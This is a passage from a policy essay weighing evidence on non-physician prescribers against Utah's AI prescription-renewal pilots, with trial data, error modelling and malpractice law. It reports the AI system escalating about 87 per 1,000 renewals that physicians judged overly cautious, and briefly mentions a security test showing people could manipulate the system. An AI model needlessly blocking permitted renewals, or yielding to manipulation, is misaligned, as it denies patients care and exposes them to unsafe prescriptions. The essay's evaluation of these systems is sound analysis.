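The gain in access has therefore been small. In private insurance data from New Mexico and Louisiana, only 1.5 per cent of patients who started a psychiatric drug got it from a psychologist. Patients in metropolitan areas were more likely to do so, which weakens the case for these laws as a remedy for rural shortages. *Supply of mental health practices after prescriptive authority expansion for psychologists* (Shoulders and Plemmons, 2025) found that the number of psychology and counselling practices rose after the laws passed. But prescribing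 psychologists presumably account for little of that growth, because counsellors cannot prescribe and very few psychologists do.

The small number of prescribers also limits how many patients researchers can study. The 1.5 per cent comes to about 4,600 people. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would occur in four or five of them, and researchers would struggle to distinguish a doubling of that rate from chance.

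### Psychologists compared with physicians

The best evidence on individual patients comes from insurance claims, the bills that clinics and pharmacies send to insurers. *Correction to “Assessing the safety and efficacy of prescribing psychologists”* (Hughes, Niznik and colleagues, 2026) corrects swapped headings and patient counts for two comparisons in their 2025 article. The main results, which still stand, cover 307,478 privately insured people in the two states who started a psychiatric drug between 2005 and 2021.

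The study dealt with the problem of easier patients in two ways. Everyone in it was starting a drug, so nobody had already settled on a treatment that suited them. The researchers then weighted the patients to make the groups alike. In the simplest version of this method, a patient who saw a psychologist but had only a one in ten chance of doing so, given their history, counts ten times, for themselves and for nine similar people who went to a physician. The weights took account of age, sex, diagnoses, physical illnesses, earlier therapy and emergency visits, the drug, the place and the year.

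| In the first year, psychologists' patients had | Compared with psychiatrists' patients | Compared with primary care physicians' patients |
|---|---|---|
| Visits for an adverse drug event | 24% lower rate | Similar |
| Several psychiatric drugs at once | 20% lower rate | 175% higher rate |
| Psychiatric emergency visits | Similar | 138% higher rate |
| Failure to keep taking the drug | Similar | 28% lower rate |

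Hughes and colleagues conclude that psychologists appear to be as safe and effective as psychiatrists. They suggest that the differences between psychologists and primary care physicians may reflect differences between specialist and primary care. That is reasonable, because people who see specialists tend to be more ill. But if a difference in illness remained after weighting in that comparison, one could also have remained in the comparison with psychiatrists. Psychiatrists may see the most seriously ill patients, which would make psychologists look safer than they are. The weights can only account for what an insurer knows, which doesn't include how severe a depression was or whether the patient was thinking about suicide.

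Claims data also miss a lot of harm. They don't record a ten-kilo weight gain or a loss of interest in sex if the patient puts up with it. If a patient feels worse and stops taking the tablets without telling anyone, the only trace is a gap in the pharmacy claims. A doctor who treats a rash caused by the drug may bill only for the rash. Claims don't include symptom scores either, so the study cannot show whether anyone's depression improved.

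This insurance database also does not identify who wrote a prescription. In *Psychotropic deprescribing across different prescribing professions in New Mexico and Louisiana*, Hughes, Niznik and colleagues (2025) inferred the prescriber from the patient's visits in the 30 days before the first prescription. They credited a psychiatrist if the patient had seen one, otherwise a primary care physician, and a psychologist only if the patient had seen neither.

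If a woman sees a non-prescribing psychologist for talking therapy and her family doctor, whom she last visited in the spring, starts her on sertraline by phone, the method would attribute the prescription to the psychologist. Most psychologists in both states cannot prescribe, and the researchers describe no step to check whether the psychologist held a prescribing certificate. Most results held when they excluded patients who had also seen another prescriber, such as a nurse practitioner, but that would not exclude a patient whose doctor prescribed by phone without a recent visit.

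A national estimate by some of the same researchers shows that this kind of error can be large. *Psychotropic Medication Prescribing Across Medical Providers, 2016–2019* attributes 2.2 per cent of psychiatric prescriptions to psychologists and 33.5 per cent to psychiatrists. The country had about 28,600 psychiatrists and, in 2019, 171 psychologists with state prescribing authority. If both percentages were right, the average prescribing psychologist would have written about eleven times as many prescriptions as the average psychiatrist. It is much more likely that the data misattribute other people's prescriptions to psychologists. The claims study's error is probably smaller, because it used a different method in two states where some psychologists do prescribe, but nobody has measured it.

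The researchers who produced this evidence have a stake in it. Robert McGrath, a co-author of most of these papers, has directed a university programme that trains psychologists to prescribe. According to the UNC Eshelman School of Pharmacy (2024), where Hughes earned a doctorate, legislators in three states asked Hughes to testify on prescribing bills, and supporters of such bills used Hughes's work in three more. The team also included a psychiatrist. A stake doesn't make a result wrong, but another group should repeat the analysis with data that identify the prescriber, such as Medicare's.

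### Do psychologists take patients off drugs?

Supporters of the state laws have long argued that psychologists would prescribe less than physicians because they can offer therapy instead. Their slogan is "the power to prescribe is the power to unprescribe." Hughes and colleagues tested this in December 2025 on 139,119 patients from the same database who were still taking a psychiatric drug 90 days after starting it. They followed each patient for up to a year and expected psychologists to take patients off drugs more often than any other group of prescribers.

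About half the patients stopped their medication completely within the year, whoever had prescribed it. On the other two measures, psychologists' results fell between those of psychiatrists and primary care physicians. Among psychologists' patients, 53 per cent had a gap of 30 days or more in the supply of a drug, with no replacement, compared with 48 per cent of psychiatrists' patients. In the separate comparison with primary care, the figures were 52 per cent for psychologists' patients and 64 per cent for physicians'.

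Neither measure captures clinical decisions very well. A gap may mean that the clinician advised a break or that the patient forgot. When the researchers required a gap of 90 days, the difference between psychologists and psychiatrists was no longer statistically significant. The other measure counts any lasting cut in the number of days each prescription covers, so a worried clinician who moved a patient from 90-day to 30-day prescriptions at the same dose would count as having cut back.

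Robiner and Tompkins describe a survey of 43 prescribing psychologists, who reported that their patients took nearly three drugs on average and that more patients received drugs alone than therapy alone. The sample was small, and the respondents may not be typical.

If half of all patients who settle on a drug stop taking it within the following year, many renewal requests come from people for whom stopping is a real possibility. Legion's system, which only renews prescriptions, can refer these patients to a clinician but cannot plan a taper.

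### Suicide after the laws changed

Economists have tried to avoid the problem of easier patients by counting everyone in a state, whoever treated them. In *Deaths of Despair*, Roy Choudhury and Plemmons (2021) compared suicide rates in New Mexico and Louisiana with those in the other states from 1999 to 2018. They used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the two states after they passed laws letting psychologists prescribe and subtracts the change elsewhere over the same years. For example, if suicides rose by 20 per cent elsewhere and by 14 per cent in New Mexico, the six-point difference would be attributed to the law.

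The economists found that suicide rates were 5 to 7 per cent lower than they would have been without the law. The rate fell by 7 to 8 per cent among men, but suicides rose by about 8 per cent among women, which the paper's abstract does not mention. The rise appeared only after the economists added controls for the make-up of the people who had died, including sex, age and marital status. The law could have changed that make-up too, so the result for women may be an artefact of the method.

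The size of the overall effect is hard to believe. At 2004 rates, about 940 people a year would die by suicide in the two states, so a fall of 5 to 7 per cent means roughly 45 to 65 fewer deaths a year. Even with the 171 prescribing psychologists the two states had in 2019, which was more than in earlier years, each would have had to prevent a suicide about every three years. The timing is also odd, because the study counts New Mexico's law from 2003, but psychologists there wrote their first prescriptions in 2005.

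Because the evidence comes from only two states, other events in either one can look like effects of the law. Hughes, McGrath and Thomas (2022), in *Evaluating the impact of prescriptive authority for psychologists*, tried to reduce this risk by constructing a closer comparison for each state. For the suicide analysis, they compared New Mexico with a weighted average of Alaska, Idaho, Montana and Nevada, chosen to match New Mexico's suicide rate and population before psychologists began to prescribe. They did the same for Louisiana using six other jurisdictions, and treated both laws as starting in 2005.

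Suicides did not change in New Mexico, the state that accounted for most of the earlier result. Louisiana's suicide rate did not change immediately, but it then rose by 0.12 fewer deaths per 100,000 people a year than the rate in the artificial state. Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana the same year psychologists there began to prescribe. It disrupted mental health care and displaced much of the population, and a mixture of other states cannot fully account for that.

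The same researchers also counted deaths whose recorded cause was a mental illness. In New Mexico these fell immediately by 4.55 per 100,000, or about 90 deaths a year, when only a handful of psychologists had started to prescribe. The codes they used include dementia, which accounts for most deaths in the category. A few psychologists prescribing antidepressants are unlikely to have prevented dozens of dementia deaths within months, so a change in how doctors filled in death certificates seems a more likely explanation.

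A more recent county-level study covers 2016 to 2019. *Reduce Suicide Rates by Expanding Psychologists Prescriptive Authority*, the researchers' summary published by the Archbridge Institute, links the laws to better access to care, and better access to fewer suicides. It also reports that the fall in suicides followed access to the whole mental health workforce, including psychiatrists, more closely than access to psychologists alone. Three of the five states with laws had no prescribing psychologists when Robiner and colleagues counted them in 2019, so something else probably improved access there. The summary also equates a 3 per cent fall with 1.6 fewer deaths per 100,000, which is puzzling because it implies a suicide rate above 50 per 100,000, several times the national rate.

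These estimates have already shaped the policy argument. Hughes and co-authors also built a cost model, *Examining psychologist prescriptive authority as a cost-effective strategy for reducing suicide rates* (2023), based on the finding that the laws reduce suicides. They estimated savings of more than $12 million per 100,000 people over 20 years, a figure that depends on the accuracy of the suicide estimates.

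State death rates are just as poor at revealing harm. If psychologists' patients had died by suicide twice as often as other patients, the extra deaths would have been too few to notice among the hundreds of suicides in each state every year. Supporters therefore cannot fairly use these figures to claim that the laws saved lives or were safe.

### Nurse practitioners

Comparing states makes more sense for nurse practitioners, because a change in the law affects thousands of prescribers at once. Alexander and Schnell (2017), in *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered*, studied 18 states that let nurse practitioners prescribe without a physician between 1990 and 2014. The 18 include states that first require a period of supervision, so the results cover temporary oversight as well as immediate independence.

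In a large telephone survey, people reported an average of 3.4 days of poor mental health in the past month, and this fell by 0.17 days a month, or about two days a year, after the laws changed. Deaths linked to mental health also fell, but the estimate for the whole country was too uncertain to rely on. The fall was clearer in counties with fewer than one psychiatrist per 30,000 people, where these deaths dropped by a further 11 per cent and suicides by a further 7 per cent. Prescriptions for antidepressants and antipsychotics rose most among people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, as one would expect if nurses were treating people who had previously gone without.

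The measure of deaths is broad and includes accidental poisonings (about a third of the total), drownings, and accidents with guns and trains. Overdose deaths rose at very different speeds in different states during those years, and no southern state had changed its law by 2015, so some of the apparent benefit could come from where the opioid epidemic hit hardest. Alexander and Schnell checked whether the timing of the laws followed changes in unemployment, insurance or the number of clinicians, and found no sign that it did. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out an effect of the epidemic.

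One study found that opioid prescriptions rose after nurse practitioners gained independence. Lozada and colleagues (2020) found a bigger difference among individual prescribers in Medicare data for 2015. Their criteria for over-prescribing included giving an opioid to more than half of one's patients. By these criteria, 8 per cent of nurse practitioners in primary care over-prescribed, compared with 3.8 per cent of physicians. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants in states that allowed independent prescribing were more than 20 times as likely to over-prescribe as those in states that restricted it.

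Opponents of independent practice often quote that last figure, but state law accounts for part of it. Where a state forbids nurses to order strong opioids, they cannot over-prescribe them, and the same prescriptions may go out under a physician's name. Nurses who work in pain clinics could also raise the average. Even so, the doubled rate among nurse practitioners is a reason for caution with drugs that patients ask for by name. Utah's pilots avoid this problem by excluding controlled substances.

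The strongest study of nurse practitioners covered emergency care, not psychiatric drugs. In *The Productivity of Professions*, the economists Chan and Chen (2022) used records from 44 emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, which had let nurse practitioners work without a physician's supervision. Patients who arrive when more nurse practitioners are on duty are more likely to see one, however ill they are. The economists compared these patients with those who arrived at other times. This came close to random assignment, so they did not have to rely on patients' records to make the groups alike.

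On average, emergency patients treated by nurse practitioners did worse than those treated by physicians. They stayed 11 per cent longer and had 20 per cent more preventable hospital admissions in the next 30 days. This is the best-designed comparison in the record, and it should lower confidence in the more favourable studies that relied on weighting. But emergency patients are strangers with undiagnosed and sometimes dangerous problems, and treating them is much harder than renewing an antidepressant for a stable patient.

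Chan and Chen also found more variation within each profession than between the two. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner does better than a randomly chosen physician 38 per cent of the time. When a state licenses a profession, it accepts that whole range of clinicians and gets roughly average results. Approving an AI system amounts to approving a single prescriber for everyone, and that prescriber may be better or worse than average.

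There is little evidence on nurses prescribing psychiatric drugs. Naidoo and colleagues found only 20 reports worldwide, most of them surveys or interviews. Only one was a randomised trial, and it neither assigned patients truly at random nor blinded its assessors to who had treated them. The review excluded studies that dealt only with antipsychotics, although nurses and physician assistants now write more of Medicare's antipsychotic prescriptions than psychiatrists do. Hughes and colleagues' studies of insurance claims exclude nurse practitioners.

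The remaining work mostly describes who prescribes and how much. Yang, Trinkoff and colleagues (2017), in *Nurse Practitioner Independent Practice Authority and Mental Health Service Delivery*, examined 61,457 visits to community health centres to see whether independent practice changed nurse practitioners' role in mental health care. A University of Maryland dissertation, *Impact of State Nurse Practitioner Practice Authority on Mental Health Service Delivery*, concludes that independence can expand this role. It also found that nurse practitioners who treated young people on Medicaid had similar psychiatric prescribing patterns to physicians. This is mildly reassuring, but the patterns would also be similar if both groups were over-prescribing.

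### Pharmacists

Pharmacists are a useful comparison because many prescribe under a protocol, a set of written rules much like those that govern Utah's AI systems. In *Effectiveness and safety of pharmacist prescribing*, Teahan, Sharp and colleagues (2026) reviewed 39 studies, most of them American, from five countries. The studies compared pharmacists' patients with other prescribers' patients on 153 outcomes.

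| Result | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No significant difference | 74 |
| Significantly better with pharmacists | 46 |
| Better with other prescribers | 4 |
| No statistical test reported | 29 |

The very favourable results in the table come from weak evidence. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for 142 outcomes and low for the other 11. Twenty-eight of the studies did not assign patients at random, and many of these did not adjust for differences between the groups. Unadjusted studies will tend to favour pharmacists if physicians keep the difficult patients. The randomised trials also had problems, often because patients dropped out or the researchers described the assignment poorly.

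The most common outcomes were mostly measurements, such as blood pressure and blood sugar. These suit a protocol because a pharmacist can measure the result and adjust the dose by rule. Depression has no equivalent measurement, so success with blood pressure tablets is weaker evidence about antidepressants than the total of 39 studies might suggest. Only six of the 32 studies of effectiveness involved pharmacists who prescribed independently. In most of the others, the pharmacist worked under a protocol or an agreement with a physician.

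### What produced this record, and what software shares

Overall, recorded harm did not rise much when states allowed trained people who wanted the job to prescribe. This matches what evaluators of the military's ten prescribing psychologists found in the 1990s. Smaller harms could have gone unnoticed, and nurse practitioners did worse than physicians with opioids and in emergency departments. These results come from particular people working under particular conditions, and software meets only some of those conditions.

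Because few psychologists prescribe, any fault in their prescribing could harm only a limited number of patients. If each of the 226 prescribing psychologists treats 300 people, they reach about 68,000 patients across six states after more than twenty years. An AI renewal service could reach that many in one state within a year or two, so a fault would hurt more people before anyone noticed it. But 100,000 patients would include about 100 cases of a harm that affects one patient in 1,000, compared with four or five in the psychologists' data. Software could therefore produce much better evidence than psychologists did, if someone records what happens to the patients.

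Prescribing psychologists also selected themselves. They already held a doctorate and a licence, and they chose to pay for more training. Fewer than 2 per cent of psychologists in those states have gained prescribing authority this way. The Hospitalist reports that many who take the courses do not intend to prescribe and want the knowledge for working with physicians or testifying in court. Those who do prescribe are presumably more interested in the subject than the average psychologist, and probably more careful. By contrast, a company applies on an AI system's behalf because it expects to make money, which gives a regulator no evidence of how cautious the system is.

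Software resembles prescribing psychologists most closely in how it refers patients. Psychologists pass difficult patients to physicians, and most must stay in touch with the patient's regular doctor. Utah's renewal systems escalate cases, and their rules exclude the riskiest drugs. But psychologists can notice more, because many also provide therapy and may see a patient every week or two, when they can hear about a new job or sleepless nights. The software has contact with the patient only when a prescription is due for renewal.

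Referring less stable patients to clinicians will also make the AI system look good. The clinicians' patients will have more emergency visits and side effects, whatever the quality of the AI system's decisions. The same problem makes the comparison of psychologists with psychiatrists so hard to interpret. Utah could easily test the AI system more fairly than prescribing psychologists have been tested, by sending a random share of eligible requests to clinicians instead and comparing the two groups over a year.

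The prescriber's personal risk is the hardest feature to measure, but it may matter a good deal. When New Mexico's and Louisiana's prescribing laws were new, Psychiatric Times' *Prescribing Psychologists Practicing Medicine Without License* asked whether psychologists would accept full legal responsibility for drug reactions, and whether they could handle a 3 a.m. call about an unexpected side effect. These questions were meant as objections, but someone who may have to take that call, and could lose a licence over it, has good reason to refer a doubtful case. Personal risk is not enough to keep prescribers cautious when an employer pushes hard against caution, as Cerebral and Done did. An AI system faces no personal risk, so any caution it has must come from the people who set its rules and are held responsible for its mistakes.

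## What tests of AI prescribing show

Researchers have far less evidence on AI prescribers than on prescribing psychologists and nurse practitioners. Legion's psychiatric pilot has not yet treated a patient, so the direct evidence comes from a Doctronic study of urgent care, nine months of data from Doctronic's Utah pilot, and a few trials in which software chose a drug or dose. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old records or small panels of experts.

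### Doctronic's urgent-care study

Doctronic's case for the pilot relied heavily on a study by its own staff. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce and convinced the founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely. The study, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), examined 500 consecutive telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. Each patient had a text conversation with the AI system, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video.

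The AI system's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of visits, and the treatment plans were compatible in 99.2 per cent. Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the clinicians received the system's note before the visit. A clinician who has just read that a patient probably has sinusitis is more likely to reach the same diagnosis, so the note may account for some of the agreement.

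A language model, GPT-4, decided whether each pair of notes matched. For treatment, it judged whether the two plans were consistent and safe, allowing for minor differences. This test was loose, and in 19 visits the plans passed even though none of the system's top four diagnoses matched the clinician's. Hayat and colleagues explain that some clinicians had written down a symptom instead of a diagnosis. But compatible plans are also easy to produce because many urgent-care complaints get similar advice whatever their cause. GPT-4 rated the overall similarity of the notes at an average of only 6.1 out of 10.

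Agreement with clinicians is also not the same as quality. Hayat and colleagues cite a study of another company's system at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system, in which AI and clinicians agreed in only 57 per cent of 461 visits. Expert reviewers still rated 77 per cent of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67 per cent of the clinicians'.

One physician reviewed the 97 Doctronic visits with mismatched diagnoses (the headline figure implies 95). The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 visits and the clinician's in nine. In another 36 the two diagnoses were in fact the same, and in 17 it was unclear which was better. The review was not blind, because the physician could recognise the AI's notes by their style. Doctronic told Utah that its system was superior in 36.1 per cent of the mismatched cases, or 35 of the 500 visits.

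The study's biggest weakness as evidence for the pilot is that it did not test renewals. Its patients had a median age of 39, and their most common diagnoses were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis. Urgent care mostly involves diagnosing a problem and starting a short treatment, whereas renewing an antidepressant involves deciding whether a drug the patient has taken for months still suits them.

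### Results from the Utah pilot

The pilot has at least tested renewals. In its first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. They thought 69 per cent of the escalations were appropriate and the rest overly cautious, as Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget reported. The table applies those percentages to 1,000 cases.

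| The system's decision | The physician's view | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

The system leans towards caution, as the state told the medical board, but only slightly. It escalated 87 cases unnecessarily and recommended 65 renewals that the physician was not ready to approve.

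The table also shows roughly how many doubtful cases the system caught, which is more important. Physicians thought that 258 of the 1,000 cases needed more than a simple renewal, and the system had escalated 193 of them, or about three quarters. That is much less reassuring than 91 per cent, but it is a somewhat harsh measure, because a physician who wants a recent blood test has not necessarily found a danger.

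A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, and usually agreed with the system. If only cases where both physicians disagreed with the system count as misses, the number of misses falls from 65 to about 22, and the system caught about nine in ten. But the published results describe this second review only for disagreements, where it could only improve the system's score. A second physician might also have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first approved.

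The same gap makes it hard to assess the state's claim that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Measuring that properly would require two physicians to review the same random sample of cases without seeing each other's answers.

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it was too cautious. Utah's AI office says it is in no hurry for that change. Unless the system gets better information about patients, a lower threshold for approval would probably reduce the 87 unnecessary escalations but lead to more doubtful renewals.

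Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises more recent data, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI system completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI system and there were safety concerns.

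The gap between 2,317 and 600 is surprising for a system that recommends renewal in 72 per cent of cases. The most likely explanation is that the percentages leave out requests that ended early, for example because the patient's drug was not on the list or the identity check failed. The 13 flagged renewals fit the earlier results better. They would be 3 per cent of about 430 reviewed renewals, the same share in which both physicians disagreed during the first five months. At that rate, a system working alone would issue about 300 such renewals in every 10,000.

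Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. After about three months, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy officials also said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that the disagreements ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Physicians were still authorising every renewal at that stage, so the clean record reflects their work as well as the software's. A few hundred renewals across some 190 drugs would also include few antidepressants, and the published percentages combine all the drugs.

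The office said at the time that it had no robust evidence of benefits either, though people had mentioned round-the-clock service, help in several languages and, in some cases, more thorough questions about their medical history.

Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, criticised the pilot early on for having no plan for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Utah has since started one. Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, are checking the company's data, and that the review was still under way in mid-November. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's programme. The pilot still lacks a comparison with patients whose own doctors renewed the same drugs, which clinicians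 at these health systems could provide.

### Trials in which software chose the drug or dose

LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing. In that trial, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied patients who had received a transplant of blood-forming cells and were at risk of graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. An algorithm called daGOAT analysed laboratory results and prescribed a drug that suppresses the immune system, unless a physician vetoed the prescription.

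Vetoing orders is less work for a physician than approving them, because an order goes ahead if the physician does nothing, but someone who knows the patient can still stop the drug. In the later stages of Utah's pilots, patients get most renewals before a physician has seen the order. The transplant algorithm also had an advantage that no psychiatric system has, because it worked from laboratory measurements instead of the patient's own description.

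Software has also done well with insulin, where the measurements are just as clear. According to Medical Economics, patients with type 2 diabetes in a 2023 randomised trial who adjusted their dose with a voice assistant reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days in ordinary care. The trial had only 32 patients, and the assistant followed a dosing plan set by a clinician. Blood sugar readings show within a day or so whether a dose change worked, while an antidepressant takes weeks to show its effect.

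Depression trials have tested software that advises physicians. In a 2025 trial, Benrimoh and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to work with or without a program that estimated each patient's chance of recovery on different antidepressants. Among patients whose physicians had the program, 12 of 42 reached remission, meaning their symptoms almost disappeared. None of the 19 patients in the comparison group did.

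The difference is large mostly because the comparison group did so badly. In STAR*D, a large American trial of the 2000s, about 28 per cent of patients reached remission on their first antidepressant, almost exactly the same share as with the program. The difference between the program and comparison groups is based on 61 patients, so a few unusual cases could have changed it. Benrimoh also co-founded the company that makes the program.

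An older and much larger trial, PReDicT, was less encouraging. Browning and colleagues, who published it in 2021, followed 913 patients with depression in five European countries. An algorithm used questionnaires and a test of how patients read facial expressions to predict early whether a drug would work, so that the doctor could change it sooner if it wouldn't. After eight weeks, 56 per cent of patients in the algorithm group had responded, compared with 52 per cent in usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

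Choosing an antidepressant is difficult for software partly because most of these drugs work about equally well on average and doctors have few reliable signs of which one will suit a given patient. Utah's renewal systems don't have to make this choice, because a clinician has already chosen the drug. The depression trials matter more for any later proposal to let an AI system start an antidepressant or change the dose, and they do not yet provide strong evidence to support one.

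### Knowing medicine and knowing the patient

Medical knowledge is becoming less of an obstacle to AI prescribing. In 2024, Perlis and colleagues reported that GPT-4, given treatment guidelines, chose the experts' preferred drug in about half of 50 written cases of bipolar depression, while clinicians did so in under a quarter. Models have improved greatly since then. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reported that the company's system solved 83 per cent of a set of very hard simulated cases, while general physicians with reference materials solved 36 per cent.

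AI systems also do well on questions about medicines. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, Topol describes a 600-question test on medication. Google's AMIE system scored 58 per cent on the harder questions, while primary care physicians, who could look things up, scored 48 per cent. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, cautions that most such results come from simulated cases and do not establish safety in real care.

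AI systems do less well when they have to get the information from a person. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), primary care physicians equalled or beat an AI system on every measure across 120 telehealth encounters. The physicians' management plans scored 90 per cent and the system's 82 per cent. Some of the widest gaps were in drawing out a patient's full medical history and other symptoms. This weakness is worrying in a system that renews prescriptions, because it relies on its interview to find out what has changed.

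Results from a working clinic were more encouraging. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients talked to AMIE before an urgent-care visit. Physicians gave 44 ratings of the AI conversations. They called the conversation somewhat harmful in one and very harmful in none, and in 25 they said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. But a physician still saw each patient and could correct anything the system had missed.

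A system may also never receive information it needs. Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." In its policy memorandum, Utah's AI office gives the example of a patient on an SSRI whom another clinician has since diagnosed with bipolar disorder. The diagnosis would be in that clinician's records, but the pharmacy data would show only an active prescription. If the patient didn't mention the diagnosis, even a system with perfect knowledge of bipolar disorder would renew the drug.

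The office has proposed that Doctronic ask patients, on their first or second visit, either to let it retrieve their records or to book a free video appointment with a clinician. Patients could decline both, and the company would record why. This seems a reasonable compromise for most of the drugs on the list, but patients who want to hide something are the most likely to decline. An outside security test also showed that people who try to manipulate Doctronic's system might succeed, although the office considers harm to ordinary users unlikely.

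### Fifty errors in 10,000 renewals

If a group of clinicians and an AI system each renew 10,000 antidepressant prescriptions and make 50 dangerous mistakes, both are right 99.5 per cent of the time.

The clinicians make mistakes through haste or distraction, so their mistakes are spread more or less at random across patients. All of the AI system's mistakes involve the 50 patients who take both paroxetine and the breast cancer drug tamoxifen. It renews paroxetine for every one of them, despite the interaction between the two drugs.

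| | Clinicians | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Risk to a patient taking both drugs | 1 in 200 | Certain |
| Risk to any other patient | 1 in 200 | None |
| Chance of the same mistake at that patient's next renewal | 1 in 200 | Certain |
| Chance that 250 randomly chosen cases include a mistake | 71% | 71% |

An overall agreement rate does not distinguish these two situations, but the difference is enormous for the 50 patients. The AI system will repeat its mistake at every renewal, which could be four times a year. But if a busy doctor overlooks the tamoxifen in March, there is a good chance that someone will notice it in June.

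The contrast is less sharp in real life because clinicians' mistakes also cluster. A doctor who has never heard of this interaction will miss it every time. But a colleague or pharmacist may know about it, whereas every copy of an AI system has the same gap in its knowledge.

A fault that affects one group of patients can also be harder to find if that group is rare among early users. Utah's office acknowledges that nobody knows how the people who choose Doctronic differ from other patients. People who try an AI service first may well be younger than average, whereas most women with breast cancer are over 50. If patients on both drugs were half as common among the first users, a review of 250 cases would more likely than not include none of them. The system could then pass the review and make the error later, when more patients on both drugs use it.

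A concentrated fault is much easier to find with a deliberate test. An evaluator has to think of testing that combination, but the first invented patient on both drugs would then reveal the problem, and the company could fix it for everybody. No comparable test or repair exists for mistakes clinicians make because they are tired.

Each software update also reaches every patient at once. TechTarget reports that Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a system after approval without the scrutiny the original received.

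Asking a second AI system to check the first would help less than one might expect, because both can get the same cases wrong. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared a medical system called Doctorina with general language models on 150 primary care cases. Doctorina got the main diagnosis right in 82 per cent of cases, and Kimi, one of the general models, in 79 per cent. The published counts imply that both were wrong in the same 15 cases. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in only about six.

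Some of that overlap must come from hard cases, and physicians also did badly on the set, getting 57 per cent right. Still, a checker is most needed when the first system is wrong, and the second system also failed in more than half of those cases. Doctronic's proposal to Utah relies partly on a language model to review all patient interactions, and that model may make some of the same mistakes as the prescribing system.

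### Where software has the advantage

The comparison so far has assumed that clinicians make few mistakes, but ordinary renewals are often hurried. According to the Utah office's memorandum, a clinician covering for a colleague in many practices works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah also lets pharmacists use their own records to supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without a prescriber's permission. An AI system that asks every patient about side effects, mood and other medicines could well be more thorough than the covering clinician or the pharmacist.

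Clinicians also get tired. Linder and colleagues found in 2014 that the odds of a primary care clinician prescribing antibiotics for a respiratory infection were 26 per cent higher in the fourth hour of a session than in the first. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of computerised drug safety alerts, often because so many were trivial.

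Doctronic says its system checks for drug interactions at every renewal, and the time of day will not affect how thoroughly software does this. This advantage belongs mainly to fixed rules, such as a list of drug pairs that always stop a renewal. Hayat and colleagues describe Doctronic's system as more than 100 cooperating agents built on language models, and a language model can respond differently to the same patient at different times. The safest design would use the language model for the interview and ordinary code for the checks that must never fail.

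The other clear advantage is the record. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to log every decision point and make it available for review. If someone discovered the paroxetine mistake, the company could search the log, find all 50 patients and contact them that day. A health system would struggle to find 50 mistakes made by hundreds of clinicians, because many would have left no trace beyond a signature. The log would be most useful to people outside the company. Doctronic must include excerpts from a random sample of cases in its monthly reports to the state, and the office can ask for any other relevant information, which could include the full log.

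## Who pays when a prescription harms a patient

If Doctronic searched its log for the paroxetine mistake and found 50 patients who also took tamoxifen, some might want compensation. In the United States, patients usually seek it through a malpractice claim, a lawsuit over a clinician's negligence. State law governs most of these claims, and the states wrote it with licensed people in mind.

### How a malpractice claim works

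The patient has to show that each of five things is more likely true than not.

1. The clinician owed the patient a duty of care, which normally begins when the clinician agrees to treat them.
2. A standard of care applied, meaning what a reasonably careful clinician of the same kind would have done in that situation. Each side usually hires clinicians to tell the jury what that was.
3. The clinician fell short of the standard, which lawyers call a breach.
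4. The breach caused the injury.
5. The injury led to losses that money can make up for, known as damages, such as medical bills, lost wages and pain.

A bad result is not enough to make a prescriber liable. If a doctor asks about seizures before prescribing bupropion, the patient truthfully reports none, and the patient then has a first seizure, the doctor has probably met the standard of care and owes nothing.

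Courts generally compare a nurse practitioner with a reasonably careful nurse practitioner. In 1976, a 34-year-old California lawyer with chest pains saw a nurse practitioner. After consulting her supervising physician, she attributed the pain to a muscle spasm, and the patient went home with Valium. He turned out to be having a heart attack. The trial judge told the jury to hold the nurse to a physician's standard. In Fein v. Permanente Medical Group (1985), the California Supreme Court ruled that this instruction was wrong because the legislature had allowed nurses to do this work, but it upheld the verdict for the patient.

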